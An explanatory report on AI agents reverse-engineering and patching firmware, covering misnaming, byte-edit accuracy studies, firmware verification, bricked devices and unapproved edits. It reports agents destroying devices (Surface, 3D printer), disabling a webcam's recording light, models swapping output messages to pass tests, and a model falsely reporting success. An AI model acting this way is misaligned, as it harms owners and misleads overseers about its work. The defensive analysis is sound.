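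### How one wrong name spreads

Suppose an agent is analysing a router's update program. It finds a function that computes a number from the new firmware image and compares it with a stored value. This is a checksum test, but the agent names it `verify_signature`. The experiments above cover parts of what could happen next, and the rest is inference.

The new name first appears in the code of the function's callers, as Gemma's names did in clearbluejar's session. The installer now appears to check a signature before it writes the image to memory, so the agent names it `install_signed_update`. This second mistake is inferred, but the results on misleading names make it plausible. Some participants in the study by Basque and colleagues believed that models gave better suggestions once a few functions had good names. The researchers found no link between working in this order and better understanding.

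An agent that opens the same project in a later session finds both names but no record of how the first agent chose them. Nobody has measured how often agents check names they inherit. In the comparison with human analysts, the best agents seldom returned to a function they had already read, and an agent that sees `verify_signature` in a list has little reason to open it at all. It would have just as little reason to check a false name or note that an attacker had planted.

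The agent then reports that the router accepts only signed updates. There is some direct evidence for this step, since three people copied a model's false claim of a buffer overflow into their written explanations, though these errors were about flaws rather than names. If the manufacturer believes the agent's report, it may see no need to add a signature check.

Suppose the manufacturer adds a signature check in the next firmware version, as a new function that has only a placeholder name in the analysis. The old checksum function hasn't changed, so the ghidra-mcp server's copying feature can carry its wrong name, `verify_signature`, into the new project. Accurate matching doesn't prevent this error, because the checksum function is the same in both versions. How often the feature spreads such mistakes is unknown.

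Finally, someone finds a flaw in the new signature check and asks an agent to fix it in the compiled program. The agent searches for "signature", opens the checksum function and patches that instead. The flaw remains, and the router may start to reject undamaged updates. This last step is entirely inferred. A capable agent might notice that the function contains no cryptography, but agents in Reveree's failed runs often did not recognise a program's main algorithm.

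### Ways to limit the damage

The simplest precaution is to keep the placeholder name when the evidence for a new one is weak. The two strongest models in the misleading-names study did as well with meaningless names as with the originals, so leaving a function unnamed may make little difference to a later agent. A placeholder also shows human readers that nobody has identified the function yet.

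Another option is to store several candidate names. Koller and Schmidt found that the best of a model's three suggestions scored higher than its first choice for 14% to 27% of functions. These figures are upper limits, because the researchers used the original name to pick the best suggestion. A list could still be useful as a warning, since an analyst who sees both `verify_signature` and `verify_checksum` knows what to check.

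Choosing a name from the list automatically did not help. The candidate with the highest stated confidence was always the model's first choice, so selecting by confidence changed nothing. The researchers also tried picking the candidate that best matched other names in the function's code, but this made the results slightly worse. A typical stripped function had only two meaningful names left to compare with.

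A confidence label in the database should separate reliable names from unreliable ones across many functions. The model's own confidence may be a poor basis for this label. Le and colleagues found that when names were strongly misleading, accuracy peaked at about 55% among fairly unconfident answers and fell to about 33% at higher confidence. The label could instead record the kind of evidence behind each name, such as "known algorithm", "guess from custom code" or "confirmed by running the program". Accuracy was 85% on known algorithms and 57% on other functions, which supports labeling at least the known algorithms separately.

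A tentative prefix, as in `maybe_verify_signature`, marks a function name as unconfirmed. Unlike a comment inside the function, the prefix appears at every call, and it stays attached if a tool copies the name to another firmware version. An analyst can also find all such names with one search. None of these studies tested prefixes, and a model might ignore the "maybe" or drop it when writing a report.

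A name is easier to check if the agent adds a comment with the addresses of the instructions that led it to the name. In the router example, a signature check would need a public key, so the comment should show where the program loads one. If the agent can't find such a place, it has a reason to reconsider the name. The evidence will often have to come from outside the function, for example from its callers or from a test run. Le and colleagues likewise recommend running, testing or reviewing code whose names look suspicious, though they did not measure how well this works.

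Review matters most before bulk renaming, when an agent names hundreds of functions at once. At the 57% accuracy that Basque and colleagues measured on custom code, a batch of 1,000 names would contain about 430 wrong ones. The same study gives some support for letting a person choose the final name. Participants who read a model's summary and then renamed the function themselves tended to have a higher comprehension rate, while names written directly by the model had no such association. This is only a correlation, and careful analysts may work that way more often.

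Nobody can review thousands of names with equal care, so it makes sense to start with functions that have many callers, because a wrong name there affects the most code. Names that imply a security protection, such as "verify", "decrypt" or "safe", are also worth checking early, because a wrong one can convince a reader that the protection exists when it doesn't.

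## Can a model edit machine code without breaking the program?

Unlike a wrong function name, a wrong edit changes what the program does, and it can differ from the correct edit by a single bit. In the most detailed experiment on this question, the best of six models edited small programs correctly 98% of the time without a disassembler, but four of the six failed most of the time even with a disassembler's output. The programs were far smaller than most firmware, and the experiment left out some of the hardest parts of patching.

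### What a byte patch has to get right

A compiler works out where each instruction goes, how to encode it as bits and how far each jump has to reach. Anyone who patches the compiled program has to redo this work for the part that changes. Strzaliński's patch to the Atari game needed very little of this work because it replaced a one-byte instruction with another of the same length.

Most patches take more care, starting with finding the right place in the file to edit. A disassembler shows an instruction's memory address, which often differs from its position in the file, so the agent may have to convert the address to a file position.

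The new instruction also needs the right encoding. Arm's *Learn the architecture* (2022) explains that every instruction on AArch64, the 64-bit version of Arm's processor design, is 32 bits long. Those bits identify the operation and the registers it uses (small storage slots inside the processor), and sometimes a number or a condition. Changing one of these fields can take a single bit, and the other bits must stay the same.

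A model can also get the byte order wrong. AArch64 programs normally store an instruction's least significant byte first, but a disassembler prints the instruction as one number with the most significant byte first. The bytes in the file are therefore in the opposite order from the listing.

All AArch64 instructions are the same length, so one always fits in the place of another. Many cheap devices use 32-bit Arm processors, which also have a compact instruction set called Thumb that mixes 16-bit and 32-bit instructions. *Match & Mend* (Jänich, Sievers and Kinder, 2025) gives an example of a 16-bit jump that is moved further from its target. The longer distance no longer fits in the 16-bit instruction, so the jump needs 32 bits, which shifts all the code after it by two bytes.

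Shifting code can break a program because most jumps store the distance to their target instead of its address. If a patch inserts two bytes between a jump and its target, the jump lands two bytes short. Instructions that read constants from nearby memory can go wrong in the same way. Jumps also have a limited range. On AArch64, an ordinary jump can reach 128 megabytes in either direction, but a conditional jump can reach only one megabyte because the condition takes up some of the instruction's bits.

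A patch must also preserve whatever the surrounding code relies on. Under Arm's calling rules, a function can overwrite registers X0 to X15 but has to restore X19 to X28 before it returns. If a patch changes X19 without restoring it, the patched function may work correctly while the function that called it fails.

### Two conditions, one bit apart

The AArch64 instruction `cset w0, gt` usually follows a comparison. It sets register w0 to 1 if the first number was greater than the second, and to 0 otherwise. `cset w0, hi` does the same but treats both numbers as unsigned (never negative).

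| | `cset w0, gt` | `cset w0, hi` |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | signed | unsigned |
| Instruction as one number | 0x1A9FD7E0 | 0x1A9F97E0 |
| Bytes in file order | E0 D7 9F 1A | E0 97 9F 1A |
| Condition field | 1101 | 1001 |
| Result of "n greater than 20" for n = −1 | 0 | 1 |

The condition fields match the encodings in Arm's *CSET* (2026), the manual page for this instruction. That page also shows that `cset` is shorthand for another instruction that tests the opposite condition, so the field for "greater than" contains 1101, the code for "less than or equal". Someone could easily use 1100, the ordinary code for "greater than", and reverse the test by mistake.

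To see what the one bit does, suppose a program checks whether n is greater than 20, and n is −1. The processor stores −1 as 32 ones, which equals 4,294,967,295 when read as an unsigned number.

The comparison subtracts 20 from n and records facts about the result in four one-bit flags. According to *Condition Codes 1* (Bramley, 2013), `gt` requires a nonzero result and a negative flag equal to the signed-overflow flag. The result here is −21, so the negative flag is 1, but the signed-overflow flag is 0, so `gt` gives 0. `hi` requires a nonzero result and a carry flag of 1. The carry flag is 1 because n, read as an unsigned number, is 4,294,967,295, which is at least 20, so `hi` gives 1.

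The two instructions give the same answer whenever n is zero or more, so tests with 5, 20, 21 and 1,000 would pass with either one. If n were a temperature in degrees, a device with the wrong instruction would work until the temperature fell below zero, and then treat −1 as hotter than 20.

### Finding room for new code

Adding a check takes extra space, unlike replacing an instruction. Moving the existing code to make room would break its jumps, so the patch has to use free space. Compilers sometimes leave padding after a function, and a short addition may fit there. Otherwise the agent can look for a code cave, which is a run of unused bytes elsewhere in the program, or add a new section to the file.

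A patch that puts new code far from the original function needs a trampoline, a jump to the new code that overwrites an instruction in the function. The new code performs the added check and the overwritten instruction, then jumps back. Both jumps need correct distances, and if the overwritten instruction also contained a distance, that has to change too.

When a tool replaces a whole function, it can put a jump to the new version at the old function's starting address. Other code may have stored that address and use it to call the function later. Such calls are hard to find in a binary, but the jump still sends them to the new version.

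Extra code is a bigger problem in firmware than on a PC because the rebuilt file system may no longer fit in the space allotted to it in the firmware image.

### The direct-editing experiment

*Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) tested whether models can edit machine code themselves. Chacón Sartori wrote 100 tasks, each with a stripped AArch64 program of about 1.5 kilobytes and a request of one or two sentences. Thirty tasks involved changing a value, such as raising a threshold from 56 to 84. Another 35 involved changing a decision, such as replacing "smaller than" with "greater than". The remaining 35 involved adding logic, such as a guard against division by zero.

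Each model received the program as ones and zeros and had one attempt, without tools, to answer with a list of search-and-replace edits. Each sequence to be replaced had to occur exactly once in the file, and its replacement had to be the same length. Software then applied the edits and ran five to eight hidden tests, which covered the requested behaviour and the existing behaviour that had to be preserved.

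In half of the runs, the prompt also included a disassembler listing with the instructions, their addresses and the program's read-only data. The amount of source code had five levels, ranging from none to the exact change written as source code. Each of the six models attempted 100 tasks under all ten combinations of listing and source code, for a total of 6,000 runs.

| Runs solved | Bits only | With listing | Added logic, with listing |
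|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 99.6% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 48% | 98% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 18% | 38% | 3% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 9% | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14% | 22% | 1% |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 5% | 18% | 1% |

DeepSeek's main difficulty was turning bits into instructions. Given only the bits, it reached the 60,000-token output limit in about half of its runs. It never reached the limit when given a disassembly listing, and the cost of a solved run fell from 11 cents to about 1 cent. Ghidra and IDA produce this listing automatically, so the weakness should matter little in practice for an agent with access to either tool.

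The four weaker models almost never managed to add logic, even with the decoded listing. They could often change text or a table entry, which they could find without understanding any instructions.

Having the source code made much less difference than having the listing. The runs with a listing but no source code are the most like firmware work. In those runs, Opus solved all 100 tasks, DeepSeek solved 96, and none of the other four models solved more than 39.

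### How the edits failed

Of the 3,519 unsolved runs, only 548 reached the tests. In the others, the model ran out of output, gave no edit or gave one that the software could not apply, which wasted money but left the program intact. The 548 are more worrying because they produced an altered program that did the wrong thing. They made up 18% of all edits that reached the tests. When gpt-oss-120b was given only the bits, 103 of its edits failed the tests and 89 passed.

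Chacón Sartori sorted these 548 runs by the first problem the scoring found. In 219 runs the edit missed the part of the program that had to change, and in 292 it changed the right part but didn't produce the requested behaviour. Only 37 runs "broke the rest", meaning that the new behaviour worked but some old behaviour no longer did.

That last number understates how common side effects were. A run counted as "broke the rest" only if the requested change worked, so an edit that failed to make the change and also damaged something else went into another category. Overall, tests of the old behaviour failed in more than half of the 548 runs.

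The software could not apply many of the edits because the models got the byte order wrong. In the example above, the listing shows `1A9FD7E0`, so a model might search the file for 1A 9F D7 E0. The file stores those bytes in reverse order, as E0 D7 9F 1A, so the search finds nothing. When given the listing, the four weaker models made this mistake 228 times in total, while the two strongest never made it. It accounted for between a quarter and nearly two thirds of the edits that could not be applied from each weaker model.

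The slips did no damage in this experiment because the software required an exact match before it replaced anything. A patching tool that writes to an address without checking what is there could have put the reversed bytes into the program. Requiring the agent to state the old bytes is therefore an easy safeguard. Software can also detect most slips by reversing each group of four bytes and searching again, but Chacón Sartori calculated that automatic reversal would have solved only 65 of the 242 slips in the whole experiment.

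Claude Opus 5.5 failed 11 of its 1,000 runs. In ten of those failures, the result differed from the compiler's version by one bit. Two of the ten used the wrong register, and the other eight used a signed comparison (as in `gt`) where the program needed an unsigned one (as in `hi`).

All eight came from one family of tasks. In a typical task, the program rejects n above 65 and should now also reject n below 16. A compiler combines the two tests by subtracting 16 from n and checking whether the result is greater than 49 as an unsigned number. If n is 5, the subtraction gives −11, which is huge when read as unsigned, so the program rejects it. Opus wrote the subtraction and the comparison correctly but kept the signed condition from the original program. Since −11 is not greater than 49, the edited program accepts 5.

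With that one wrong bit, the patched program behaves almost exactly like the original. It still rejects 66 and accepts 30, but the new lower limit is missing. If the limit were a security fix, the owner would have a program that looks patched and works normally but still has the flaw.

When Chacón Sartori repeated the failing prompts, Opus was right in only 17 of 60 calls, and the other 43 answers all had the signed condition. Opus solved every task in the family when the prompt included the listing, so a disassembler helped far more with this mistake than repeated attempts did.

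### How far the results carry over

Some features of the experiment probably make agents look worse than they are. A real agent can disassemble its own edit, run the program and try again, while these models had only one attempt. The output limit also cut DeepSeek off in many runs where it might have succeeded, since it was nearly always right when it finished.

It's less clear how much an agent's tools would help the weaker models. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) tested how well models repair security flaws in source code, and found that running them as agents raised their success rates only modestly overall. Most of the gain came from finding the flaw, not from writing a better repair. Those models were older, and source code presents different problems from machine code, but the result suggests that tools may not fix a weak model's edits.

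Other features of the test make agents look better. Each program was small enough to fit in the prompt in full, so the model never had to choose which part to read. Every task changed only one line of source code, while the median security fix in an earlier study cited by Chacón Sartori changed seven. He also had the compiler start each function at a multiple of 64 bytes, which left padding between functions. In 34 of the 35 added-logic tasks, the compiler's own solution put part of the new code in that padding. No task required a code cave or a trampoline.

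AArch64 also made the task easier because its instructions all have the same length. The results don't show how the models would do with Thumb code, where one longer instruction can shift all the code after it. Five to eight tests can't cover all of a program's behaviour, so some of the runs counted as solved may contain undetected errors.

The experiment is good evidence that a leading model can change a threshold or reverse a condition in a function that somebody has already located, but weak evidence about whether it can make a fix that spans several functions in a large firmware program.

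### Leaving the encoding to a tool

An agent can write an instruction as text and let an assembler, which does the opposite of a disassembler, convert it to bytes. This prevents encoding and byte-order mistakes, but the agent can still choose the signed condition `gt` where the program needs the unsigned `hi`.

*SCRIBE* (Dai, Priyadarshan and colleagues, 2026) lets people and models edit machine code by working in C. The system decompiles one function into C, a person or model edits it, and a modified compiler turns it back into machine code. The system then writes the new function over the old one if it fits. Otherwise, it puts the new function in padding or a new part of the file and adds a jump to it.

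Decompiled code can look right and still compile into a broken program. Dai and colleagues give the example of a hashing function that fills in a 64-byte block of settings, which the decompiler showed as seven separate variables. An ordinary compiler can rearrange separate variables in memory, and when it did, only the first four bytes of the block were correct and the later hash was wrong. SCRIBE avoids this by reading the variables' original positions from the binary and making the compiler keep them.

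To measure how often this works, the researchers decompiled and recompiled tens of thousands of functions, one at a time, without changing what they should do. With the Hex-Rays decompiler, 66.2% of the functions passed the program's tests before SCRIBE's memory-layout fixes and 80.7% afterwards. With Ghidra, the final figure was 46.5%, mostly because the compiler rejected much of Ghidra's output. Even with Hex-Rays, about one function in five failed, so an agent that relied on this method would need another way to patch those functions.

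The results on real flaws are better. SCRIBE patched 13 of 14 known vulnerabilities in common Linux tools, in functions of up to 2,145 lines. Eighteen people then tried to patch three of these vulnerabilities with and without SCRIBE. They succeeded in all 54 attempts with it and in two of 54 without it. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in all 27 attempts with SCRIBE and in none of 27 without it.

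These numbers show the value of correct recompilation more than the models' skill at repair. The three vulnerabilities were among the 13 that SCRIBE was already known to handle, and everyone received the official fix as source code. The attempts without SCRIBE also used decompiled C code and an ordinary compiler, so they don't show how well the models would have edited the bytes directly. One of the flaws was a single wrong variable name, which a short byte patch might have fixed.

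In the failed attempts, both the people and the models usually began with a correct patch. When the tests failed because of errors in the decompiled code, they assumed that the patch was wrong and replaced it with worse ones. The models made up to 30 attempts this way. An agent that relies on tests should therefore first recompile the function unchanged and test it, to check whether the decompiled code already causes failures without the patch.

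Dai and colleagues evaluated SCRIBE only on programs for 64-bit PC processors. They also tried Arm processors, but unstable tests and slow emulation prevented a full evaluation. They note that the larger files could be a problem on embedded devices.

Jänich and colleagues patched real firmware without a language model. Their tool compiles a fixed version of an open-source library, finds the parts that differ from the device's copy, and transplants them into that copy, adjusting every jump and data reference. On 30 firmware images from Netgear, TP-Link, D-Link and Tenda, it patched 126 of 131 vulnerable library files, and all 126 passed their tests. Automated patching of firmware libraries is therefore practical when a source-code fix exists. This method doesn't help with a manufacturer's own code, because outsiders don't have the source.

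### Checks on a finished patch

The quickest check is to compare the patched file with the original byte by byte and disassemble whatever differs. This shows every change, including any that nobody asked for. If the request was to change one threshold but the comparison shows edits in three functions, something has gone wrong.

A byte comparison lists changes but doesn't show whether they are correct. Changing D7 to 97 looks equally minor whether it fixes a signed comparison or breaks one. Chacón Sartori also compared edits with the compiler's version of the same change, but someone patching a program without its source has no such version. About half of Opus's correct edits to instructions changed fewer bytes than the compiler did, so a difference from the compiler's version isn't necessarily an error. Byte comparison is less useful after recompilation, when a small fix may replace a whole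 function.

Tests run the program, so they can catch mistakes that look harmless in a comparison. They should cover the old behaviour as well as the new, with values on both sides of every limit and some negative numbers. In the temperature example, only a test with a negative number would distinguish `gt` from `hi`.

A patch can also pass a test without making the requested change. When Chacón Sartori asked for a reversed condition, some models left the condition alone and swapped the two messages that the program printed. The output was correct, so the run counted as solved. If the same condition had also controlled a motor, the device would have displayed the right message while the motor still followed the original condition.

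The most important test of a security fix is whether it stops an attack that worked before the patch. Jänich and colleagues had no such attacks for their firmware images, so the 126 successes show that the libraries still worked but not that the flaws were gone. In a separate experiment, they had attacks for 14 vulnerabilities in libraries they compiled at three optimisation levels, and the tool succeeded in 32 of 42 cases (76%). The two experiments used different libraries and settings, so the missing attacks may not explain the whole gap in success rates, but 76% is the better-supported figure for how often the tool removes a flaw.

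Equivalence checking can cover inputs that nobody thought to test. It often uses symbolic execution, which treats an input as an unknown and works out the conditions under which the program takes each path. Given the `gt` and `hi` versions of the temperature test, a checker would find that they disagree for every negative n.

The main obstacle to checking an edit with symbolic execution is the number of paths through the program, which can double with every branch. *Can LLMs Recover Program Semantics?* (Feng and Saha, 2025) used symbolic execution to help models simplify deliberately obscured code, but had to drop many programs because they had too many paths. The largest remaining file had 829 lines. Checking only the patched function is more realistic than checking a whole firmware program, but it can miss effects on the rest of the code.

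A patch is supposed to change what a program does, so a checker shouldn't require the patched program to behave exactly like the original. *VeriBin* describes a checker for compiled patches that allows the patched program to reject more inputs than the original but not to accept new ones. The output must stay the same for every input the patched program still accepts. This rule suits security fixes, which often only reject dangerous input.

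However, the rule doesn't require the patch to fix anything. Opus's failed lower limit would probably pass, because the patched program handles nearly every input as the original did. A single test with n = 5 would expose the mistake, so an equivalence check can't replace testing the new behaviour.

Firmware also has effects that a checker may not model. A patch that changes the number a program writes to a motor controller, or delays the write by a few microseconds, can make the motor behave differently without changing the program's ordinary outputs.

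## What happens when altered firmware reaches a device?

A faulty patch can't do physical harm until a device runs it. Someone first has to rebuild the firmware image and install it, and the device may check the image several times before running it. These checks can stop damaged or unauthorised firmware, but they don't test whether an edit is correct. In 2026, AI agents disabled at least two devices, a laptop and a 3D printer, though neither case involved a machine-code patch.

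### From the edited program to the first start

After someone repacks the edited program into an image and updates the checksums, the device may verify a digital signature and compare the version number with the oldest one it accepts. It then writes the image to flash memory, which keeps its contents without power, and restarts.

| Step | Faults it can catch | Faults that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Repacking | A file system too large for its space | Any edit that fits |
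| Checksum | Accidental damage, or an edit without a new checksum | Any edit with a new checksum |
| Signature check | Any change made after signing | A mistake made before signing |
| Version check | A release older than the device allows | A mistake in a new release |
| Writing to flash | A failed write, if the device reads the data back | A perfect copy of a bad image |
| First start | A crash in the startup code | A fault that appears later |

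The temperature mistake described earlier, where one wrong bit makes a device treat −1 as hotter than 20, could pass every step. It doesn't change the image's size, and the checksum matches once someone recomputes it. If the manufacturer signs the image as a new release, the signature and version number are also valid, and the device starts normally.

The version check is necessary because an old release keeps its valid signature. Without the check, an attacker could reinstall a genuine version that has a known flaw. An agent can also reintroduce such a flaw by accident if it patches an outdated copy of the firmware. The version check catches this only if the rebuilt image keeps its old version number.

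The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers these protections in SP 800-193, *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018). Regenscheid's 2017 draft requires a device to verify the signature before it completes an update. For example, the device can check the image in working memory, or write it to a spare part of the flash and switch over only if the signature is valid. The guidelines are mainly for PCs, servers and network equipment, and many cheaper devices do much less.

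### Checksums and signatures

Suppose a device computes its checksum by adding all the bytes and keeping the remainder after division by 256. The correct temperature instruction consists of the bytes E0 D7 9F 1A, which are 224, 215, 159 and 26 in decimal. Their sum is 624, so the checksum is 112. The wrong instruction has 151 instead of 215, which makes the sum 560 and the checksum 48.

If the image still contains the old checksum of 112, the device rejects it because the new sum is 48. But an agent can do the same addition and store 48 instead. Real checksums use more complicated formulas, but they are usually just as easy to compute. *Everything I own, owned*, a security engineer's blog post, describes how Claude Opus 5 edited a webcam's firmware so that the recording light stayed off, recomputed the MD5 hash (a longer kind of checksum) and installed the result, which the webcam accepted.

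The manufacturer creates a digital signature with a secret private key, and the device verifies it with a matching public key. In a toy version of RSA, a common signature method, the public key could be the pair 7 and 187, and the private key 23. To sign the checksum 112, the manufacturer raises it to the 23rd power, divides by 187 and keeps the remainder, 107. The device raises 107 to the 7th power, divides by 187 and gets a remainder of 112, which matches the checksum of the original image.

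The edited image has a checksum of 48, but the old signature still gives 112, so the device rejects the image. Signing 48 would require the private key. Anyone could work out the key from numbers this small, but real RSA keys usually have more than 600 digits.

The simple sum would also be unsafe to sign. The wrong instruction lowers the total by 64, so an agent could add 64 to an unused byte and make the old signature valid again. Manufacturers therefore sign a cryptographic hash, which is designed so that nobody can find a second image with the same hash.

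### What secure boot stops

Some devices check signatures only during an update. The Elgato Key Light Mini, a Wi-Fi lamp in the same blog post, rejects unsigned updates but doesn't check its firmware again at startup. Claude found a flaw that let someone on the lamp's network disable the update check, and the lamp then accepted a modified image.

Secure boot repeats the check every time the device starts. It begins with code that an attacker can't change, often stored permanently in the processor. This code verifies the bootloader, which verifies the next program before running it. Secure boot would have stopped the lamp from running its modified firmware, however it got into the flash. It also stops an owner's agent from installing a harmless repair, unless the device lets owners add their own keys.

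The protection works only if the checking code is sound. Microsoft used its Security Copilot to find vulnerabilities in three open-source bootloaders, including U-Boot, that could let an attacker run code of their choice.

Secure boot doesn't help when an agent works inside the manufacturer's signing process. If an engineer asks an agent to patch a component and the agent makes a mistake, the company's build system may automatically sign the faulty image. The signature proves that the image came from the company, not that anyone checked the edit. Every customer's device will accept the image, and automatic updates could install it on thousands of them. The version check may then prevent owners from going back to the earlier, correct release.

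A manufacturer can reduce this risk by denying the agent access to the signing system. A person would review the changes and test results for one finished image and approve its hash. The system would sign only an image with that hash, so if the agent changed the image after approval, the system would not sign it.

### How firmware faults differ from application faults

When an application on a PC writes to a forbidden address, the operating system usually stops the application, and the user can restart it. Microcontrollers often lack this protection. *SoK* (Li, Wang and Zhou, 2026), a large study of microcontroller firmware, explains that a program can damage its own memory and keep running, then crash much later in unrelated code. An agent that looks only at the crash may patch the wrong place.

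Some addresses refer to hardware rather than ordinary memory. In one firmware sample from the study, the program reads one such address to learn where data for the USB controller is stored. In decompiled code, this read looks much like reading a variable. An agent that replaced it with a constant could break the USB connection even though the new code looked reasonable.

Timing can also be part of what firmware does. Another sample creates delays with a loop that counts down from 999 for every millisecond. The loop does no other work, so an agent or an optimising compiler might remove it, and the firmware could then use a component before it is ready. *LoopHIL* (Shah, Sara and colleagues, 2026) gives a radio example in which a timer that is off by half a percent causes no error in the transmitter, but the receiver rejects everything the transmitter sends.

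Flash memory can also contain data that is unique to one device. *Anatomy of a Brick* (2026) describes a TP-Link router that stopped working after its owner installed an image that lacked the bootloader, the network addresses and the Wi-Fi calibration values the factory had measured for that board. An image copied from another router of the same model would have supplied a bootloader but the wrong calibration values.

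Firmware can match a device's processor but still be meant for a different board. In *Plugging Things In to See What Happens* (2026), the author misidentified an e-reader and spent about 90 minutes on firmware for a different board with the same processor, and the agent, Claude Code, didn't notice the mistake.

### Devices that agents have disabled

Jack Darcy, a security researcher in Australia, asked Microsoft Copilot to adjust the screen's backlight on a Microsoft Surface laptop (Claburn, *Microsoft has mostly repaired flaw in Surface hardware*, The Register, 12 June 2026). Copilot wrote and ran four Python scripts that sent commands to the embedded controller, a small processor that manages the laptop's hardware. Copilot was looking for the backlight setting, but some of the commands wrote data, which overwrote the controller's firmware.

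The laptop kept working because the controller had already loaded its program into working memory. After a restart, the controller tried to load the damaged copy and the laptop would not start. Darcy said the read and write commands were mixed together in one numbering scheme, so no range was safe to try. He also said many devices require someone to hold a button or connect a jumper before allowing such writes, but the Surface did not.

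Darcy and Microsoft disagree about how serious the flaw is. Darcy says it disables a laptop permanently and can require a new motherboard. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Surface Flaw Allowed Unprotected Devices To Be Bricked*, Microsoft describes a restart loop that can occur only if the user has administrator rights and has turned off Secure Boot. Microsoft has released updates for most of the affected models.

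In *Thanks a lot Claude*, published on 6 May, Walklate (2026) describes using Claude to try to fix an Anycubic Kobra S1 3D printer that kept freezing at startup. Claude suspected the network connection and edited the startup sequence in late April. It turned off networking and added a script with an endless loop, which took up the printer's only processor core. Walklate could no longer log in over the network to remove the loop. Claude apologised and had no solution.

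Both accounts come from the owners. In both cases, the agent experimented directly on the device without a tested way to undo its changes. The e-reader above also had a corrupted bootloader, but its owner doesn't say that the agent caused the damage.

No published account from 2025 or 2026 appears to describe an agent disabling a device with a machine-code patch. This is weak evidence that such patches are safe, because few people may have installed one and failures may go unreported. *Everything I own, owned* describes a patch that its author had Claude find for a monitor but had not dared to install because the monitor was expensive.

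### Getting a device working again

The difficulty of the repair depends on which part of the flash is damaged. OpenWrt, a project that makes free router firmware, explains that a router with damaged settings can still start in a failsafe mode. If the main system is damaged, the bootloader can install a new one. If the bootloader itself is damaged, the owner may need direct access to the hardware.

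Some devices keep two firmware images in separate slots. An update goes into the unused slot, and the bootloader can return to the old image if the new one doesn't start. But a device with the temperature mistake starts normally, so it would never switch back. The printer might not have switched back either, since its operating system started before the loop began. A stricter design requires the new firmware to confirm within a few minutes that it is working, for example by checking that the network is available. Two slots also don't protect anything the images share, such as the bootloader or calibration data.

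Other designs store a recovery image where the main firmware cannot access it. According to Microchip's *Mutable Code/Data Recovery*, this image can be a limited version that only needs to start an update. Dell EMC describes servers that start from a recovery image, restore the main chip and then take the recovery image offline again. Buyers can look for NIST's terms, as summarised by the firmware company AMI. A "protected" platform resists unauthorised changes but may have no full means of repair, while a "recoverable" one can detect corruption and restore itself.

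The processor in Walklate's printer has a permanent recovery mode that accepts instructions over USB even when the normal system is unusable. Walklate learned about it from people who modify these printers, then held down a button on the circuit board and repaired the files from a PC. The owner of the TP-Link router used a hardware programmer, a tool that clips onto the flash chip and reads or writes it directly.

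A flash programmer is much more useful for restoring a device if there is a full copy of that device's own flash, including its calibration data. Anyone who lets an agent write to a device should therefore make this copy first and store it where the agent can't change it. On a device with secure boot, the restored firmware still needs a valid signature.

Regenscheid's draft allows an exception to the signature requirement if a person physically authorises the change, for example by pressing a button. Authorisation through a remote console doesn't count. The rule is meant to stop malware, and it would also stop an agent that controls the computer but can't press the button. The draft also recommends saving the failed image before overwriting it, which would let an engineer find out what the agent changed.

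### Testing before installation

An emulator runs firmware without putting a device at risk, and emulation works fairly well for Linux-based products. *FirmCure* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used language-model agents to start 21 firmware images from ten manufacturers. All 21 images opened network ports, and 19 had services that answered requests. The agents achieved this partly by creating missing files and bypassing code that needed absent hardware. Tests on firmware emulated this way can show whether a patched web server still has a flaw, but not whether the bypassed code works.

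Microcontroller firmware is much harder to emulate. Li and colleagues used existing tools to try to fuzz 4,571 firmware samples for Arm's Cortex-M processors, which means feeding them many generated inputs to look for crashes. They could fuzz only 34.5% of the samples with any of the tools. One-hour runs covered about 10% of the code on average, so a patch elsewhere in the program would not have run.

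The researchers also examined 100 crashes more closely. An automatic tool suggested causes for 98, and manual checks showed that inaccurate emulation, not flaws in the firmware, caused all 98. A crash in an emulator is therefore weak evidence that a patch is faulty. Running the original firmware with the same inputs helps, because if both versions crash, the patch is probably not the cause.

Many of the false crashes occurred because the tools assumed a standard memory layout. When firmware used memory at another address, the emulator reported an error. The tools also sent hardware signals before the firmware was ready for them, or returned values that the real component would never produce. Long delay loops ran so slowly that some tools stopped before finishing them.

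Manufacturers should be able to do better, because they have the hardware documentation these tools lacked. *EmbedGym* (2026) offers simulated boards on which agents can change sensor readings and press buttons. Its component models come from datasheets and open-source drivers, so they may lack behaviour that those sources omit.

The remaining option is to test on real hardware. Shah and colleagues gave six models four radio tasks and connected them to transmitters, receivers and measuring instruments. With ordinary coding tools, the models completed 13 of 24 runs. With LoopHIL, which adds specialised tools, expert notes and automatic checks, they completed 19. The gain must come from these additions, because the hardware was connected in both conditions, though Shah and colleagues attribute it to having hardware in the loop. The models were writing new firmware rather than patching an existing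 binary.

In seven of the runs without LoopHIL, a small model reported success that the hardware measurements didn't support. Tests of altered firmware therefore need measurements that the agent can't edit. LoopHIL also blocks commands that would exceed radio limits, but it calculates some of those limits from values the agent's firmware declares, which could be wrong. When altered firmware controls a motor or a heater, a fuse or thermal cut-off is safer than this kind of check because it works whatever the firmware does.

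## How does an agent come to make a change nobody approved?

A change is unapproved if the person responsible for the analysis neither asked for it nor accepted it, even if the edit is technically correct. This can happen when the request is vague, the agent goes beyond its task, the agent makes a correct edit in the wrong file, or one approval covers many later edits. The harm depends partly on the tool, because some tools keep edits in the analysis database and others write to the program file.

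### From a request to an unwanted edit

An engineer might ask an agent to "clean up" a function in a router's update program, meaning that it should add better names and comments. But analysts also use the phrase for overwriting junk instructions in the database so that the decompiler prints simpler code. An agent that understands the request this way might overwrite a version check that looks redundant. The function would then be easier to read, but the database's copy of the program would no longer have the check.

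Ready-made prompts can be just as open-ended. mrexodia publishes a sample prompt for solving a small puzzle program in IDA Pro, which tells the agent to rename variables and functions and to change types where necessary. That is reasonable for a puzzle, but in a shared firmware project the same prompt would authorise any number of edits without specifying any of them.

An agent can also go beyond a clear task. Suppose an engineer asks why a camera rejects a settings file. The agent suspects a length check, patches the program so that the check always passes, and runs it in an emulator. The file now loads, which confirms the guess, and the agent explains the check correctly. If it forgets to reverse the patch, however, the check no longer works in the program the engineer gets back. The agent had a reason for the patch, since changing code is an ordinary way to test an idea, but the engineer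 had asked only for an explanation.

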